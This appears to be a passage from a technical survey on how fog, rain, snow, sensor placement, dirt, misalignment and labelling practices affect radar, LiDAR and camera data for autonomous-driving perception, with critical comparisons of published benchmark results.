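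A model can learn little from the few points that most radars output. On nuScenes, the best LiDAR detector that Paek and colleagues cite had an mAP of 69.7, and the best radar-only detector had 4.9. K-Radar therefore keeps the radar's full output, which gives the echo's power for every combination of 256 distances, 107 horizontal angles, 37 vertical angles and 64 speeds. Each frame has 65 million values and takes up about 260 megabytes. At ten frames a second, one such radar would produce 20 terabytes in about two hours, which is the low end of what a whole vehicle produces in a day. Few fleets are likely to store that much, so the radar data used in training will mostly be sparse points.

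Radar data also transfer poorly between sensors. Paek and colleagues warn that pretraining on K-Radar may not help much on RADIATE, a British radar dataset, partly because the two radars differ in resolution and in the power values they record.

Another weakness is ghost targets. A radar wave may bounce off a guardrail, hit a car and return the same way. The radar calculates position as if the wave had travelled in a straight line, so it reports a second car behind the guardrail. *L4DR* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained a filter to remove such noise from radar point clouds. At the paper's chosen setting, the filter removed 95% of the noise points, but also 22% of the points on real objects.

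Pedestrians and cyclists return weak echoes, and echoes from large objects nearby can mask them. In *RADE-Net*, Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues (2026) trained a radar-only detector on K-Radar's full radar output, condensed to 21 megabytes per frame. On four kinds of road user, the detector's average precision was 56.8 for cars, 41.0 for buses and trucks, 5.4 for pedestrians and 1.5 for bicycles.

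Physics is part of the reason, but K-Radar also contains few pedestrians and bicycles to learn from. On View-of-Delft, a Dutch dataset, Huang and colleagues list a radar-only detector with an AP of 31.0 for pedestrians and 65.1 for cyclists. The same network reached 55.6 and 75.0 with LiDAR. A radar detector can evidently learn to find cyclists if the data contain enough of them, though it still scores lower than one using LiDAR, especially on pedestrians.

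### Radar against LiDAR in real bad weather

K-Radar is the main public test of radar in real fog, rain and snow. For their weather comparison, Leitgeb and colleagues, some of whom work for the radar-chip maker Infineon, trained RADE-Net on cars only. They compared its results with published scores for LiDAR and camera-LiDAR models, including Voxel-RCNN and MixedFusion. The last column below, from Huang and colleagues, shows results for RTNH, a network that Paek and colleagues designed for radar, when it runs on LiDAR points instead. All figures are AP for cars. A predicted box needs an overlap of only 0.3 with the true box to count, so a box of the right size can be almost a metre off to one side.

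| Weather | RADE-Net (radar) | Voxel-RCNN (LiDAR) | MixedFusion (camera and LiDAR) | RTNH (LiDAR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60.7 | 81.8 | 84.5 | 73.1 |
| Overcast | 72.0 | 69.6 | 76.6 | 76.5 |
| Fog | 85.4 | 48.8 | 53.3 | 84.8 |
| Rain | 55.4 | 47.1 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Sleet | 63.6 | 46.9 | 49.6 | 53.4 |
| Light snow | 68.6 | 54.8 | 68.7 | 80.3 |
| Heavy snow | 67.6 | 37.2 | 44.9 | 52.9 |
| All frames | 64.1 | 46.4 | 55.1 | 72.7 |

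Radar looks clearly better in bad weather than the models in the two middle columns, but not than the LiDAR model in the last column. It leads the camera-LiDAR model by 32 points in fog and 23 in heavy snow, and roughly ties with it in rain and light snow. It leads the LiDAR model in the last column by less than a point in fog, and trails it in rain, in light snow and over all frames.

The large radar lead in fog is doubtful. The LiDAR scores differ widely, and it is unclear why. The Voxel-RCNN column looks odd because its score over all frames is 35 points below its score in normal weather, even though normal weather makes up more than a third of the dataset. The last column is not fully comparable with RADE-Net either. The two papers report overall APs of 47.4 and 37.4 for the radar version of RTNH, so their test conditions probably differ. Using revised labels, Huang and colleagues report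 that LiDAR scored 89.2 in fog, while the better of two radar models scored 79.3.

Radar's lead is more convincing in sleet and heavy snow, where RADE-Net beats every LiDAR model in the table by at least ten points. But Paek and colleagues attribute the LiDAR's losses in these conditions mainly to frost and snow on the front of the sensor, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of snow in the air. Their labelling may also favour radar. Where the LiDAR had lost an object, the annotators drew its box from the radar image and a dashboard camera. An object that only the radar recorded therefore counts as a miss for the LiDAR model. An object that was unclear in every sensor gets no box, so missing it lowers neither model's score.

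Raising the required box overlap to 0.5 lowers RADE-Net's overall AP on radar from 64.1 to 39.0 and RTNH's on LiDAR from 72.7 to 37.8. The same change lowers both scores by only 7 to 10 points when the test ignores height, so much of the error lies in the vertical position and size of the boxes.

### Why radar scores higher in fog than in clear weather

RADE-Net's average precision is 25 points higher in fog than in normal weather. Fog cannot strengthen a radar echo, so the foggy scenes must be easier. Huang and colleagues suggest that the labelled objects are closer in bad weather, and Leitgeb and colleagues adopt this explanation. Objects 50 to 75 metres away make up 26.8% of the labelled objects in normal weather and 22.7% in bad weather.

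That difference is too small to explain the gap. If a detector found every object within 50 metres and none beyond, the change in distances would raise its recall by only about four points. The difference may be larger in fog than the average for all bad weather, but the choice of roads seems a likelier cause. According to Paek and colleagues' list of recordings, K-Radar contains only six foggy drives, all by day, with four on mountain roads and two at roadside parking spaces. The normal-weather drives include highways, city streets at night and alleyways lined with parked cars.

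The easier scenes also raise the LiDAR scores. RTNH's AP on LiDAR is 12 points higher in fog than in normal weather, even though fog harms LiDAR. A higher AP in fog is therefore not evidence that a sensor works well in fog. Comparing two sensors in the same scenes is more informative. Huang and colleagues did this with PointPillars, a standard detection network, using the revised labels. LiDAR led radar by 33 points in normal weather, 12 in fog and only 3 in heavy snow, but by 40 in rain.

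The lead may have narrowed in fog partly because both sensors score so high there that little room is left for a gap. The wider lead in rain fits the finding that rain weakens both signals by similar amounts, though differences between the roads could also explain it. K-Radar includes no rain rates or visibility measurements, and it defines fog as weather in which distant objects are "dimly visible", so these scores can't be compared with the ITU's formulas.

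### Is radar weatherproof?

Fog in the air barely affects radar, but heavy rain does, especially when the radar has to detect pedestrians. Much of the research that seems to show that radar withstands bad weather takes this for granted. In *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera*, Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues (2026) simulated connected vehicles that share their sensor data in rain and fog. They degraded the camera and LiDAR data but left the radar data untouched, because they knew of no validated model of how weather degrades radar, so their results cannot show that radar withstands rain. Their heaviest rain was 40 millimetres per hour, and their vehicles sensed up to 140 metres ahead. By the ITU's formula, a radar echo from that distance in that rain would lose more than 4 dB, or almost two thirds of its power.

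Huang and colleagues likewise left the radar data unchanged when they added simulated fog to View-of-Delft. This does little harm, since real fog would have removed so little of the signal. In K-Radar's real recordings, they counted fewer LiDAR points in bad weather but found no clear link between the weather and the number of radar points. But the scenes differed, and traffic strongly affects the radar count because the sensor responds most to moving objects.

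Few studies have tested radar directly. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, found much less research on radar faults than on camera and LiDAR faults. One exception is *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024), which reports measurements with a pedestrian target in artificial rain and fog at the German test facility CARISSMA. In a model calibrated on these measurements, rain degraded the radar slightly more than the LiDAR in relative terms. Without calibration, the model's predictions for radar differed significantly from the measured ranges in both rain and fog. One possible reason is water on the radar's cover, which a formula for signal losses in the air does not account for.

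## How do mounting position, dirt and misalignment change the data?

Water on a radar's cover weakens the signal even when the air is clear, and many other causes of bad data also start on the vehicle. Possenti and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano group these causes by origin in their taxonomy of sensor faults. They also released software with 94 routines that imitate the faults by altering clean recordings.

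| Origin of the fault | Examples | Camera routines | LiDAR routines | Radar routines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Weak laser, dead pixels, failed antenna elements | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Environment | Fog, mud, ice, glare | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Calibration | Misaligned mount, thermal drift | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Software | Lost or late data | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Several at once ("synergistic") | Cracked lens with condensation | 3 | 3 | 3 |

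The counts show how many effects the group programmed, not how often each fault occurs on the road. The table omits mounting position because it is a design choice, but mounting position determines what a healthy sensor records and how much dirt reaches the sensor.

### What the mounting position decides

*Forehead or Headlights* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2023) lists LiDAR positions on production cars from 0.4 to 1.8 metres above the ground. The Nio ET7 has its LiDAR above the windscreen at about 1.6 metres, the Xpeng G9 in the headlights at 0.6 metres, and the Arcfox αS-HI above the number plate at 0.4 metres.

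A sensor mounted high can see over other cars. Suppose a car 1.5 metres tall is driving ahead, and the far end of its roof is 15 metres from the sensor. If a LiDAR is mounted 1.8 metres above the road, its line of sight over that roof drops to 1.2 metres at a distance of 30 metres, so it can still hit the top 30 centimetres of an equally tall car there. If it is mounted half a metre above the road, the first car hides the second completely unless the second is off to one side.

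Height also affects how well the beams cover the road. If beams are 0.2 degrees apart and one meets the road at 50 metres, the next meets it at 55 metres for a sensor 1.8 metres up, but at 77 metres for a sensor half a metre up. *Can you see me now?* (2024) compared two identical simulated LiDARs, one in the grille and one at the top of the windscreen. The grille LiDAR had larger gaps in its coverage of the road, and traffic blocked it more often.

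Close to the car, however, neither a high nor a low LiDAR is always better. The lowest beam reaches the road at a distance of h/tan(a), where h is the sensor's height and a is the beam's downward angle. With the beam angles that Li, Qian and colleagues simulated, this distance is 6.7 metres for a LiDAR at 1.8 metres and 2.3 metres for one at half a metre. Three metres in front of the higher sensor, the lowest beam is still a metre above the ground and would pass over a toddler. Yet *Can you see me now?* found a shorter blind spot on the road for the high sensor. Part of a high sensor's blind zone lies over the car's own bonnet, and the rest depends on the beam angles. The car's roof can also block some of a roof LiDAR's beams, which *CODEI* (2025), a method for choosing and placing sensors, takes into account.

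A lidar's mounting height hardly changes the number of points on a distant, unobstructed car. With beams 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and vertically, the rear of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall receives about 350 points at 25 metres, 90 at 50 metres and 22 at 100 metres.

| Position | View | Dirt, damage and heat |
|---|---|---|
| Roof | Over traffic and, from a raised mount, all the way round; weak close to the body | Farthest from spray and gravel; exposed to sun and wind |
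| Behind the windscreen | High, but forward only | The car's wipers clean the glass; the glass takes some light from each pulse on the way out and back |
| Grille or bumper | Good just ahead of the car; traffic blocks the rest | In the path of spray, slush and stones; good airflow |
| Corners or headlamps | Along the sides and into side streets; needs several sensors | About as exposed as the bumper; headlamps get hot |

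The entries on dirt and heat rest mostly on engineering judgement. 42how's *How to configure the LiDAR* (2022), a trade article, says that sand and gravel are less likely to hit a roof sensor. *In or On?*, an article in Electronic Design, says that the grille has good airflow. The headlamp maker ZKW (2021) says that temperatures inside a headlamp range from −40 to 105 °C and that LiDARs typically tolerate less than 105 °C. A measurement of how fast dirt builds up at each position would be more useful.

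### How much does placement change detection scores?

LiDAR placement is hard to test on real roads because no two drives meet the same traffic. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Impact of Multi-LiDAR Placement on Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, therefore used the driving simulator CARLA. They replayed the same scenes with four 16-beam LiDARs in different layouts modelled on the cars of companies such as Toyota, Cruise and Ford. For each layout, they collected about 45,000 frames, fine-tuned several detectors on 90% of them and tested on the rest, so each model was tested on the same layout it was fine-tuned on.

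Changing the LiDAR layout changed average precision for cars by up to 9.8 points. The detector PointRCNN scored 38.5 with the four LiDARs stacked in the centre of the roof and 48.3 with them in a line across it. For PV-RCNN, a stronger detector, the best and worst of the four main layouts differed by only 5.3 points. The stack was PointRCNN's worst layout for cars but its best for a mixed class of box trucks, motorcycles and bicycles. Hu and colleagues note that the stack spreads its LiDAR points more evenly, which puts more of them on cyclists.

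Small changes to a LiDAR layout can matter as much as the choice of layout. When Hu and colleagues tilted the side LiDARs of a pyramid-shaped arrangement, PointRCNN's score for cars fell from 44.3 to 36.9. Even with a fixed layout, PV-RCNN gained 3.5 points between sparse and dense traffic, about two thirds of the gap between its scores with different layouts.

Retraining a detector for every candidate layout is slow. Li, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LiDAR Placement Optimized for 3D Scene Understanding?*, proposed a score that needs no training, as part of a system called Place3D. They divide the space around the car into small cubes and use simulated drives to estimate how often each cube contains road, a car, a building, empty space and so on. The unpredictability of a cube v is its entropy,

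H(v) = −Σ p·log p

where p is the share of frames in which the cube holds a given class, and the sum runs over all classes. A cube that always contains road has an entropy of 0, while one that contains a car half the time and nothing otherwise has an entropy of 0.69. The placement score is

M-SOG = −(1/N)·Σ H(v)

where the sum covers the N cubes that the LiDAR beams cross. A score closer to zero is better. A search program then samples many layouts, keeps the best-scoring ones and samples the next batch near them.

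The formula oddly gives layouts better scores when their beams cross cubes whose contents are already predictable, even though measurements are most useful where the contents are uncertain. The support for the score is therefore mainly empirical. Layouts with better scores generally produced better models on clean simulated data, but the link was weaker on data with simulated weather and sensor faults.

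For the main comparison, Li, Kong and colleagues trained models on clean data from each layout and tested them on clean and corrupted data from the same layout. The table covers two of their models. CenterPoint detects cars, and its score is AP. MinkUNet assigns a class to every LiDAR point, and its score is the overlap between predicted and true classes, averaged over the classes.

| Layout of four LiDARs | CenterPoint, clean | CenterPoint, fog | CenterPoint, snow | MinkUNet, clean | MinkUNet, fog | MinkUNet, snow |
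|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central stack | 55.8 | 23.2 | 18.9 | 65.7 | 55.9 | 25.1 |
| Line | 54.0 | 20.2 | 22.8 | 59.7 | 51.7 | 35.5 |
| Pyramid | 55.9 | 26.0 | 21.1 | 62.7 | 52.9 | 25.2 |
| Square | 54.0 | 23.4 | 19.2 | 60.7 | 55.6 | 33.5 |
| Trapezoid | 56.4 | 22.1 | 14.6 | 59.0 | 49.7 | 27.6 |
| Optimised for the task | 57.1 | 22.3 | 23.1 | 66.5 | 59.5 | 17.6 |

On clean data, the optimised layouts beat the best ordinary layout by less than a point. Li, Kong and colleagues say they also perform best in adverse conditions. They do on MinkUNet's average over six corruptions, by 0.2 points, but not in every condition. In snow, the optimised layout scored lowest of the eight layouts tested for two of the three point-classifying models with detailed results. Layouts optimised on corrupted data did better in those conditions than the layout optimised on clean data, so a designer would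 need to know the weather in advance.

Fog affects performance far more than layout does in these results. It lowers CenterPoint's score by 30 to 35 points, while the layouts in the table differ by about 3 points on clean data.

Both studies also leave out exposure to dirt, the main practical difference between mounting a sensor on the roof and on the bumper. All their LiDARs are on or above the roof and have clean windows. An optimised layout might well lose its small advantage if slush covers one of the four LiDARs.

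Later work has not filled this gap. Gamage and Donzella (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Sensor Configuration Impact on Deep Learning-Based Perception*, call research on how sensor configuration affects model performance rare. Their simulation varied the sensor type and field of view but kept the sensor in its standard position. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) compared four LiDARs with 16 to 128 beams on moving targets and found that mounting height can change which performs best, but those sensors were mounted at the roadside. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026) argues that placement scores are tied to particular models, datasets or assumptions about the surroundings. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) notes that most placement studies assume a model tuned for one fixed rig, whereas layouts vary across real fleets.

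### Dirt, water and ice on the sensor

Unlike weather in the air, dirt on a sensor moves with the car, so a patch of mud hides the same part of the view in every frame until someone removes it. Possenti and colleagues' software reproduces this by keeping a deposit's pattern fixed while the scene changes behind it.

The effect of dirt on a camera's lens cover depends on its size. The dirt is too close to be in focus, so a speck smaller than the lens opening only dims and blurs part of the image, but a larger patch of mud completely blocks the view in some directions. A water drop bends light like an extra lens and distorts the scene behind it, and condensation blurs the whole image.

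A thin film of dirt on a LiDAR weakens every pulse twice, on the way out and on the way back. If the film lets 70% of the light through each way, 49% of the echo remains, and a target that was just detectable at 200 metres is detectable only up to 140 metres. Thick dirt leaves a gap in the data instead. A patch of mud one centimetre wide on the window of a spinning LiDAR, five centimetres from its axis, blocks about 11 degrees of the view. At a distance of 50 metres, that gap is roughly 10 metres wide.

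Radar waves can pass through some dirt, but liquid water absorbs them strongly. A wet layer that weakens the signal by 3 dB each way reduces the echo to a quarter of its power. As in rain, the detection range falls by much less than the echo, here by about 30%, from 200 to 142 metres. Uneven slush or ice can also bend the beam, which shifts the measured direction of objects.

The US Department of Transportation tested covered sensors on cars already on sale. According to its summary, *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022), testers drove five models on a closed track in Ohio during one week in March 2018 and another in January 2019. All used cameras and radar, but no LiDAR, for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. Light falling snow caused no difficulty. When the testers applied ice to the sensors, every vehicle failed to work properly. Even a little slush on part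 of a heated radar could impair adaptive cruise control. Falling water made some cars brake for no reason and others speed up because they no longer detected the vehicle ahead, though they typically recovered quickly.

The testers applied the ice themselves, so the result shows how a covered sensor affects these systems but not how often ice builds up in ordinary driving. The cars are also at least seven years old now.

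In *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) studied longer-lasting damage for NHTSA, the US road safety agency. They made samples of degraded sensor covers, including sandblasted and tinted acrylic for cameras and LiDARs, and plastic panels with body filler or epoxy for radar. They then tested the most damaging kinds of degradation at three levels of severity on a vehicle following a target car. Road grime and improper repairs significantly reduced range and the number of returned points. The driver assistance systems sometimes shut down, sometimes performed worse and sometimes were unaffected.

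Of these outcomes, a shutdown harms training data the least, because it leaves a record that something was wrong. If a sensor is slightly dirty but the car still drives normally, the recordings look fault-free.

### Does cleaning restore the data?

Carmakers and suppliers combine several methods to keep sensors clear. Heaters melt ice and dry condensation, water jets loosen dirt, and air jets blow drops away. Wipers clean a sensor behind the windscreen at no extra cost. ZKW also lists coatings that repel water and oil. In *Lidar contamination*, a 2023 presentation, Paul-Henri Matha of Volvo Cars stresses that a roof sensor's cover needs good scratch resistance as well as a good cleaning system. If dirt scratched the cover during cleaning, the sensor would have a permanent fault even after the dirt was gone.

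The recovery of detection performance after cleaning is poorly documented. The slush on the heated radar in Ohio suggests that a heater alone may not keep the sensor clear. Liquid water absorbs far more at radar frequencies than ice does, so a half-melted layer could weaken the signal more than a frozen one. Cleaning with water also briefly degrades the data. If drops stay on the lens for two seconds, a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour covers about 55 metres with a blurred view.

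A useful test would count the LiDAR points on a fixed target, or measure a detector's AP, with the sensor clean, dirty and cleaned again. It would also need to cover temperatures below freezing, where washing water can turn to ice.

### Slow loss of performance

A LiDAR also degrades internally as its laser diodes lose power with age and its detectors become less sensitive or noisier. The loss of laser power shortens range most in clear air. Halving the power cuts a target's maximum detection distance from 200 to 141 metres in clear air, but only from 48 to 41 metres in fog with 100 metres of visibility.

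Possenti and colleagues also list worn scanning mechanisms, which narrow the field of view, and leaking seals, which let in dust and moisture. Individual camera pixels can fail and stay dark or bright, and light from another car's LiDAR can damage them permanently. One dead pixel among five million will rarely affect a detector. Faults in colour processing can do more harm because they alter the whole image.

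When a fraction f of a radar antenna's elements fails, the software reduces the signal by −20·log₁₀(1 − f) dB. Losing a quarter of the elements reduces it by 2.5 dB, which leaves 56% of the power. Failed elements also make the measured angles less accurate.

### What a one-degree error does

Software needs the sensor's exact orientation to convert each measurement into a position relative to the car. If the sensor has turned sideways by an angle e (a yaw error), an object at distance d appears d·tan(e) to one side of its true position. A one-degree error shifts the object by 0.17 metres at 10 metres, 0.87 metres at 50 metres, and 1.75 metres (half the width of a typical motorway lane) at 100 metres.

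If a LiDAR's yaw is off by one degree, objects 50 metres away appear almost 0.9 metres to the side of their true position. A correctly sized box for a car 1.8 metres wide would then have an intersection over union (IoU) of only 0.35 with the true box, and a pedestrian's box would not overlap the true one at all. An error of 0.37 degrees is enough to push the car's IoU below the usual threshold of 0.7. A pitch error moves points up or down. If a LiDAR points one degree lower than the software assumes, the road 50 metres ahead appears almost 0.9 metres too high and could look like an obstacle.

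Misalignment does the most damage when a model combines sensors. The camera used to record the Boreas dataset has about 30 pixels per degree, so a car 50 metres away is about 60 pixels wide. If that camera and the LiDAR were misaligned by one degree, half of the car's LiDAR points would land on the background pixels beside it.

Vibration, ageing and temperature changes shift sensors gradually, while a collision or a bad repair can shift them suddenly. Possenti and colleagues consider gradual drift especially dangerous because the car keeps driving and each sensor, checked alone, still seems to work. Giving one sensor less weight does not fix the mismatch between sensors, because its measurements may be good apart from their position.

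Late data cause a similar error, which grows with speed. The Milan software delays camera and LiDAR frames by 0.1 to 0.8 seconds, so the position of a car approaching at 20 metres per second is wrong by 2 to 16 metres. A calibration check in a garage would not reveal this fault, because parked cars beside a stationary vehicle still appear in the right place.

Faults can also occur together, as when a cracked lens lets in moisture that then condenses. The nine synergistic routines imitate such cases, but Possenti and colleagues built them by combining single faults, not from observed failures. They also haven't matched the software's four severity levels to measurements of damaged sensors. For example, the simulated LiDAR fog removes only the points beyond the visibility limit. At an extinction coefficient of 0.030 per metre, it would keep weak points up to 130 metres away, although a real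 LiDAR would probably lose most objects beyond about 50 metres. The routines can therefore be used to find which faults a model is most sensitive to, but not to estimate how much accuracy a ten-year-old car has lost.

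## How does bad weather affect labels and the make-up of a dataset?

An annotator can label only what the sensors recorded. When fog or a wet lens hides a car, the annotator may leave it out, guess its size, or copy its bounding box from another sensor's data into an image that doesn't show it. Bad weather also affects which recordings a dataset contains, because dense fog is rare and tends to occur on quiet roads.

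### What goes wrong when the annotator cannot see

Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues (2024), in *MUSES*, measured how much annotators miss when they label from the camera image alone. Their Swiss dataset has 2,500 images taken in clear weather, fog, rain and snow, by day and night. Annotators first outlined objects and surfaces using only the camera image. They then revised the labels using an enhanced image, the LiDAR scan, data from an event camera (which records changes in brightness), neighbouring video frames and a clear-weather drive along the same route. The revised labels contained about 1.5 times as many objects, so about a third of the final objects had been missing from the first pass or merged with a neighbour. The labelled area grew most in fog and at night.

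LiDAR often returns too few points in fog for annotators to label objects from the point cloud. In the foggy scenes, 43.4% of labelled objects had fewer than ten LiDAR returns, and 22.3% had none. Under the nuScenes rule, objects without returns would get no box unless a radar had detected them. Brödermann and colleagues therefore labelled the images instead, which gave them outlines but no 3D boxes.

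An annotator may draw a box of the wrong size around an object with few points. Suppose five points on the back of a van show where its rear is but not how long or tall it is. An annotator who mistakes it for a car might draw a box 4.5 metres long and 1.5 metres tall around a van that measures 5.5 by 2 metres. Even if the width and rear position are correct, the two boxes have an overlap score of 0.61. A model that draws the van's true box would then fail the usual overlap threshold of 0.7.

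When a drop on the lens hides a pedestrian who appears in the LiDAR scan, the right label for the image depends on which sensors the model will have. If the annotator copies the box into the image, a camera-only model has to learn to report a person where its input shows a grey smear, but if the annotator leaves the box out, a model that uses both sensors is penalised for a correct detection.

### How often do annotators disagree?

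Published measurements of how label error in driving data varies with the weather are hard to find. *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (2026) notes that annotator errors in low visibility have received little attention in general.

The closest figures come from outside driving. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), volunteers and a reference annotator sorted outdoor images by how much cloud hid the view. When the reference annotator had chosen "cloudy", 59% of the other votes were for "obscured" and only 21% for "cloudy". The reference annotator also changed 54% of their own exact labels when relabelling 232 images three months later. But of the images that received a visibility class both times, 94% moved by at most one class and 89% stayed on the same side of a good/poor split. People can probably tell good visibility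 from bad, but a dataset's labels may be unreliable if people sorted fog into five grades by hand.

Unclear instructions make annotators disagree more, according to *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025). Instructions for fog would need to specify how faint an object can be and still get a box. A useful experiment would have several annotators label the same set of foggy and clear frames from one road, then compare how much they disagree on each kind.

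### Driving the route again in clear weather

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) describes a labelling method built around the annotator's uncertainty. The dataset has 4,006 images, about a quarter each from fog, night, rain and snow. For every recording, the team drove the same route again in clear daylight, and software paired images from the two drives by GPS position. The software never moved backwards along the clear drive, so it did not match an image to the wrong pass where a route looped.

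Annotators first labelled the bad-weather image and left every doubtful pixel blank. They then used the clear image and the original video to fill in what they could and correct mistakes. A separate mask marks the pixels whose label changed between the two steps. Annotators kept their first label for 84.9% of pixels, relied on the clear image or video to label 7.5%, and left 7.5% blank. Sakaridis and colleagues ignore predictions on the blank pixels in both training and testing.

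The clear image can show a kerb, a wall or a pole, but not a cyclist who was there only on the foggy day. For moving objects, the annotator relies on the video, where the cyclist may become visible a second later as the car gets closer.

Labelling this carefully is slow and expensive. It took 3.3 hours per image for ACDC and a total of 11,827 hours for MUSES, where easy images took three hours and the hardest took almost nine. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) puts the labelling of nuScenes at 7,937 hours and $100,000, or about 12 minutes and $2.50 for each of some 40,000 frames. At the same hourly rate, labelling a MUSES image would cost about $60, not counting the cost of the second drive. Much of the difference comes from the task, since outlining every surface takes longer than drawing boxes, but the second pass also doubled the labelling time for MUSES.

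The extra labels improve models. Brödermann and colleagues trained one camera model on the first-pass labels and another on the final ones, and scored both by average class overlap. The final labels raised the score from 73.8 to 77.1 on MUSES and from 70.0 to 72.0 on ACDC. They made no real difference on Cityscapes, a clear-weather dataset (73.3 against 73.1). The ACDC result is more convincing because other people labelled those test images.

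Incomplete labels also make a test too easy. On a combined measure of how well it finds and outlines objects, another model from the same study scored 58.0 against the first-pass labels and 46.9 against the final ones. The gap was 10.7 points in fog and 9.1 in clear weather, so most of it has little to do with fog. Distant and dark objects are easy to overlook in any weather.

### When a model does the labelling

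Auto-labellers have the same problem as human annotators if they depend on a sensor degraded by weather. Sun, Paek and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient 4D Radar Data Auto-labeling Method using LiDAR-based Object Detection Network*, trained a LiDAR detector on the human labels for half of K-Radar and used it to label the other half. At their chosen confidence cut-off, 88% of its boxes were correct, but it found only 59% of the cars. They then trained the radar detector RTNH on these pseudo-labels and compared its AP for cars with that of an RTNH trained on human labels.

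| Weather | LiDAR labeller | Radar model, human labels | Radar model, pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.6 | 45.5 | 44.3 |
| Fog | 87.1 | 79.3 | 78.4 |
| Rain | 68.1 | 40.3 | 39.4 |
| Sleet | 59.4 | 48.1 | 28.6 |
| Light snow | 82.5 | 65.6 | 63.1 |
| Heavy snow | 50.1 | 52.6 | 50.4 |

Training on pseudo-labels instead of human labels lowered the radar model's score by almost 20 points in sleet and by no more than 2.5 in any other weather. The radar works in sleet, as the result with human labels shows, so the drop seems to come from the LiDAR's weakness in sleet, which affected the pseudo-labels. But the labeller was even worse in heavy snow, where the radar model lost only about two points.

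Location may explain the difference. About half of the labelled objects in the sleet recordings were in car parks, and the training data had no car parks in any other weather. The heavy-snow recordings came from the same types of road as the rest, so the model could learn about cars on those roads from better-labelled frames. When Sun and colleagues left out both the sleet and the heavy-snow frames, the model still reached 42.2 in heavy snow but only 10.1 in sleet. It did much better in sleet when its training included the poorly labelled sleet frames.

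Sun and colleagues also used neighbouring frames to repair labels. If a car had a box in the previous and next frames but not in the current one, software added a box at the average position. It also deleted boxes that appeared in only one frame. This raised the overall AP from 46.3 to 47.6 and the sleet score from 28.6 to 30.5. The method can fix errors that last one frame, but ice on a LiDAR blocks its view in the same direction for many frames in a row, so the neighbouring frames lack the box too.

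Pseudo-labels can also make a camera model worse. Sakaridis and colleagues adapted a model trained on Cityscapes to ACDC, using eight published methods that needed no human labels from ACDC. Before adaptation, the model's class overlap on ACDC was 38.0. Four of the methods used the model's own predictions as labels. Three of these lowered the score to between 32.8 and 36.1, and the fourth raised it to 45.7. In one case the score for sky fell from 44.2 to 5.0. Pseudo-labels are not the only possible cause, since three of the other four methods also lowered the score. Training on just 100 human-labelled ACDC images gave 47.1, better than any of the eight methods.

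### How rare is bad weather in the data?

BDD100K, a large American collection of driving images, is often used for weather experiments because its images carry weather labels. Cherukuri, Sha and Huang (2025), in *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, list these counts for the images they used:

| Weather | Images | Share of all images | Share recorded at night |
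|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 42,690 | 61% | 61% |
| Overcast | 10,009 | 14% | 1% |
| Cloudy | 5,619 | 8% | 1% |
| Rainy | 5,808 | 8% | 43% |
| Snowy | 6,316 | 9% | 40% |

There are about seven clear images for each rainy or snowy one, and the table has no row for fog. Most of the "clear" images show night scenes, while almost none of the overcast ones do. A model that does better on overcast images than on clear ones may therefore just be better at daytime scenes.

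BDD100K also has a separate set of 10,000 images with a class label for every pixel. Sakaridis and colleagues went through them by hand and found 213 rainy, 765 snowy and 23 foggy images. They consider the bad-weather labels in this set unreliable because the annotators followed the same procedure as for clear images.

Cherukuri and colleagues cite an estimate that dense fog accounts for about 0.01% of driving time in North America. At that rate, a car driven for an hour a day would be in dense fog for about two minutes a year, and a random sample as large as nuScenes would contain about four foggy frames. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would record about 36 hours of dense fog a year, but mostly in a few foggy regions, and only if the recording triggers kept the data.

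### Why foggy scenes contain fewer road users

The average foggy image in MUSES has 2.06 labelled road users, compared with 9.56 in clear weather, 7.92 in snow and 12.13 in rain. A developer would need between four and five times as many foggy images as clear ones to get the same number of labelled road users.

Brödermann and colleagues say fewer objects are labelled in fog because individual objects are harder to identify and because heavy fog occurs mostly in rural areas, where there is less traffic. Mohamed and Huang add that fewer people drive or walk when it is foggy. The shortage is therefore partly real and partly a labelling error, and the counts alone don't show how much is due to each. The high count for rain suggests that the choice of streets strongly affects the numbers, since rain doesn't put more people on the road.

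A model trained on such data could learn to associate fog with empty roads. That association would be roughly right on a country lane, but relying on it in a foggy town would be dangerous.

### Weather comes with a place, a season and a sensor

Snow also comes with bare trees, a low sun and people in thick coats, so falling snow may not be the only reason a model scores lower on winter recordings.

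Even careful datasets contain such differences. ACDC was recorded in Switzerland, close enough to the places in Cityscapes that geography should have little effect on comparisons between the two. But the team mounted its camera behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow, and in front of it at night and in clear weather, so the bad-weather images also differ from the others because they were shot through glass.

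Merging datasets to get more bad-weather data can also mix data from different sensors. An earlier study found that vehicle detection fell by up to 50% in heavy snow, but *Beyond the Snowflakes* criticises it for combining four datasets recorded with different LiDAR models. For example, the Canadian dataset CADC used a 32-channel LiDAR and the Michigan dataset WADS used a 64-channel one. Cars in CADC have fewer points, which *Beyond the Snowflakes* attributes to the sensor.

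### Measuring the quality of a recording

A label such as "snowy" says little about how much a sensor could detect. Four measurements are more informative, although each can mislead.

| Measure | How to obtain it | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | A visibility meter, or the rate at which contrast fades with distance in the image | In patchy fog, or if the meter is far from the road |
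| Points per object | Count the LiDAR points in each box and divide by the number expected at that distance in clear air | When other vehicles hide part of the object, or snowflakes fall inside the box |
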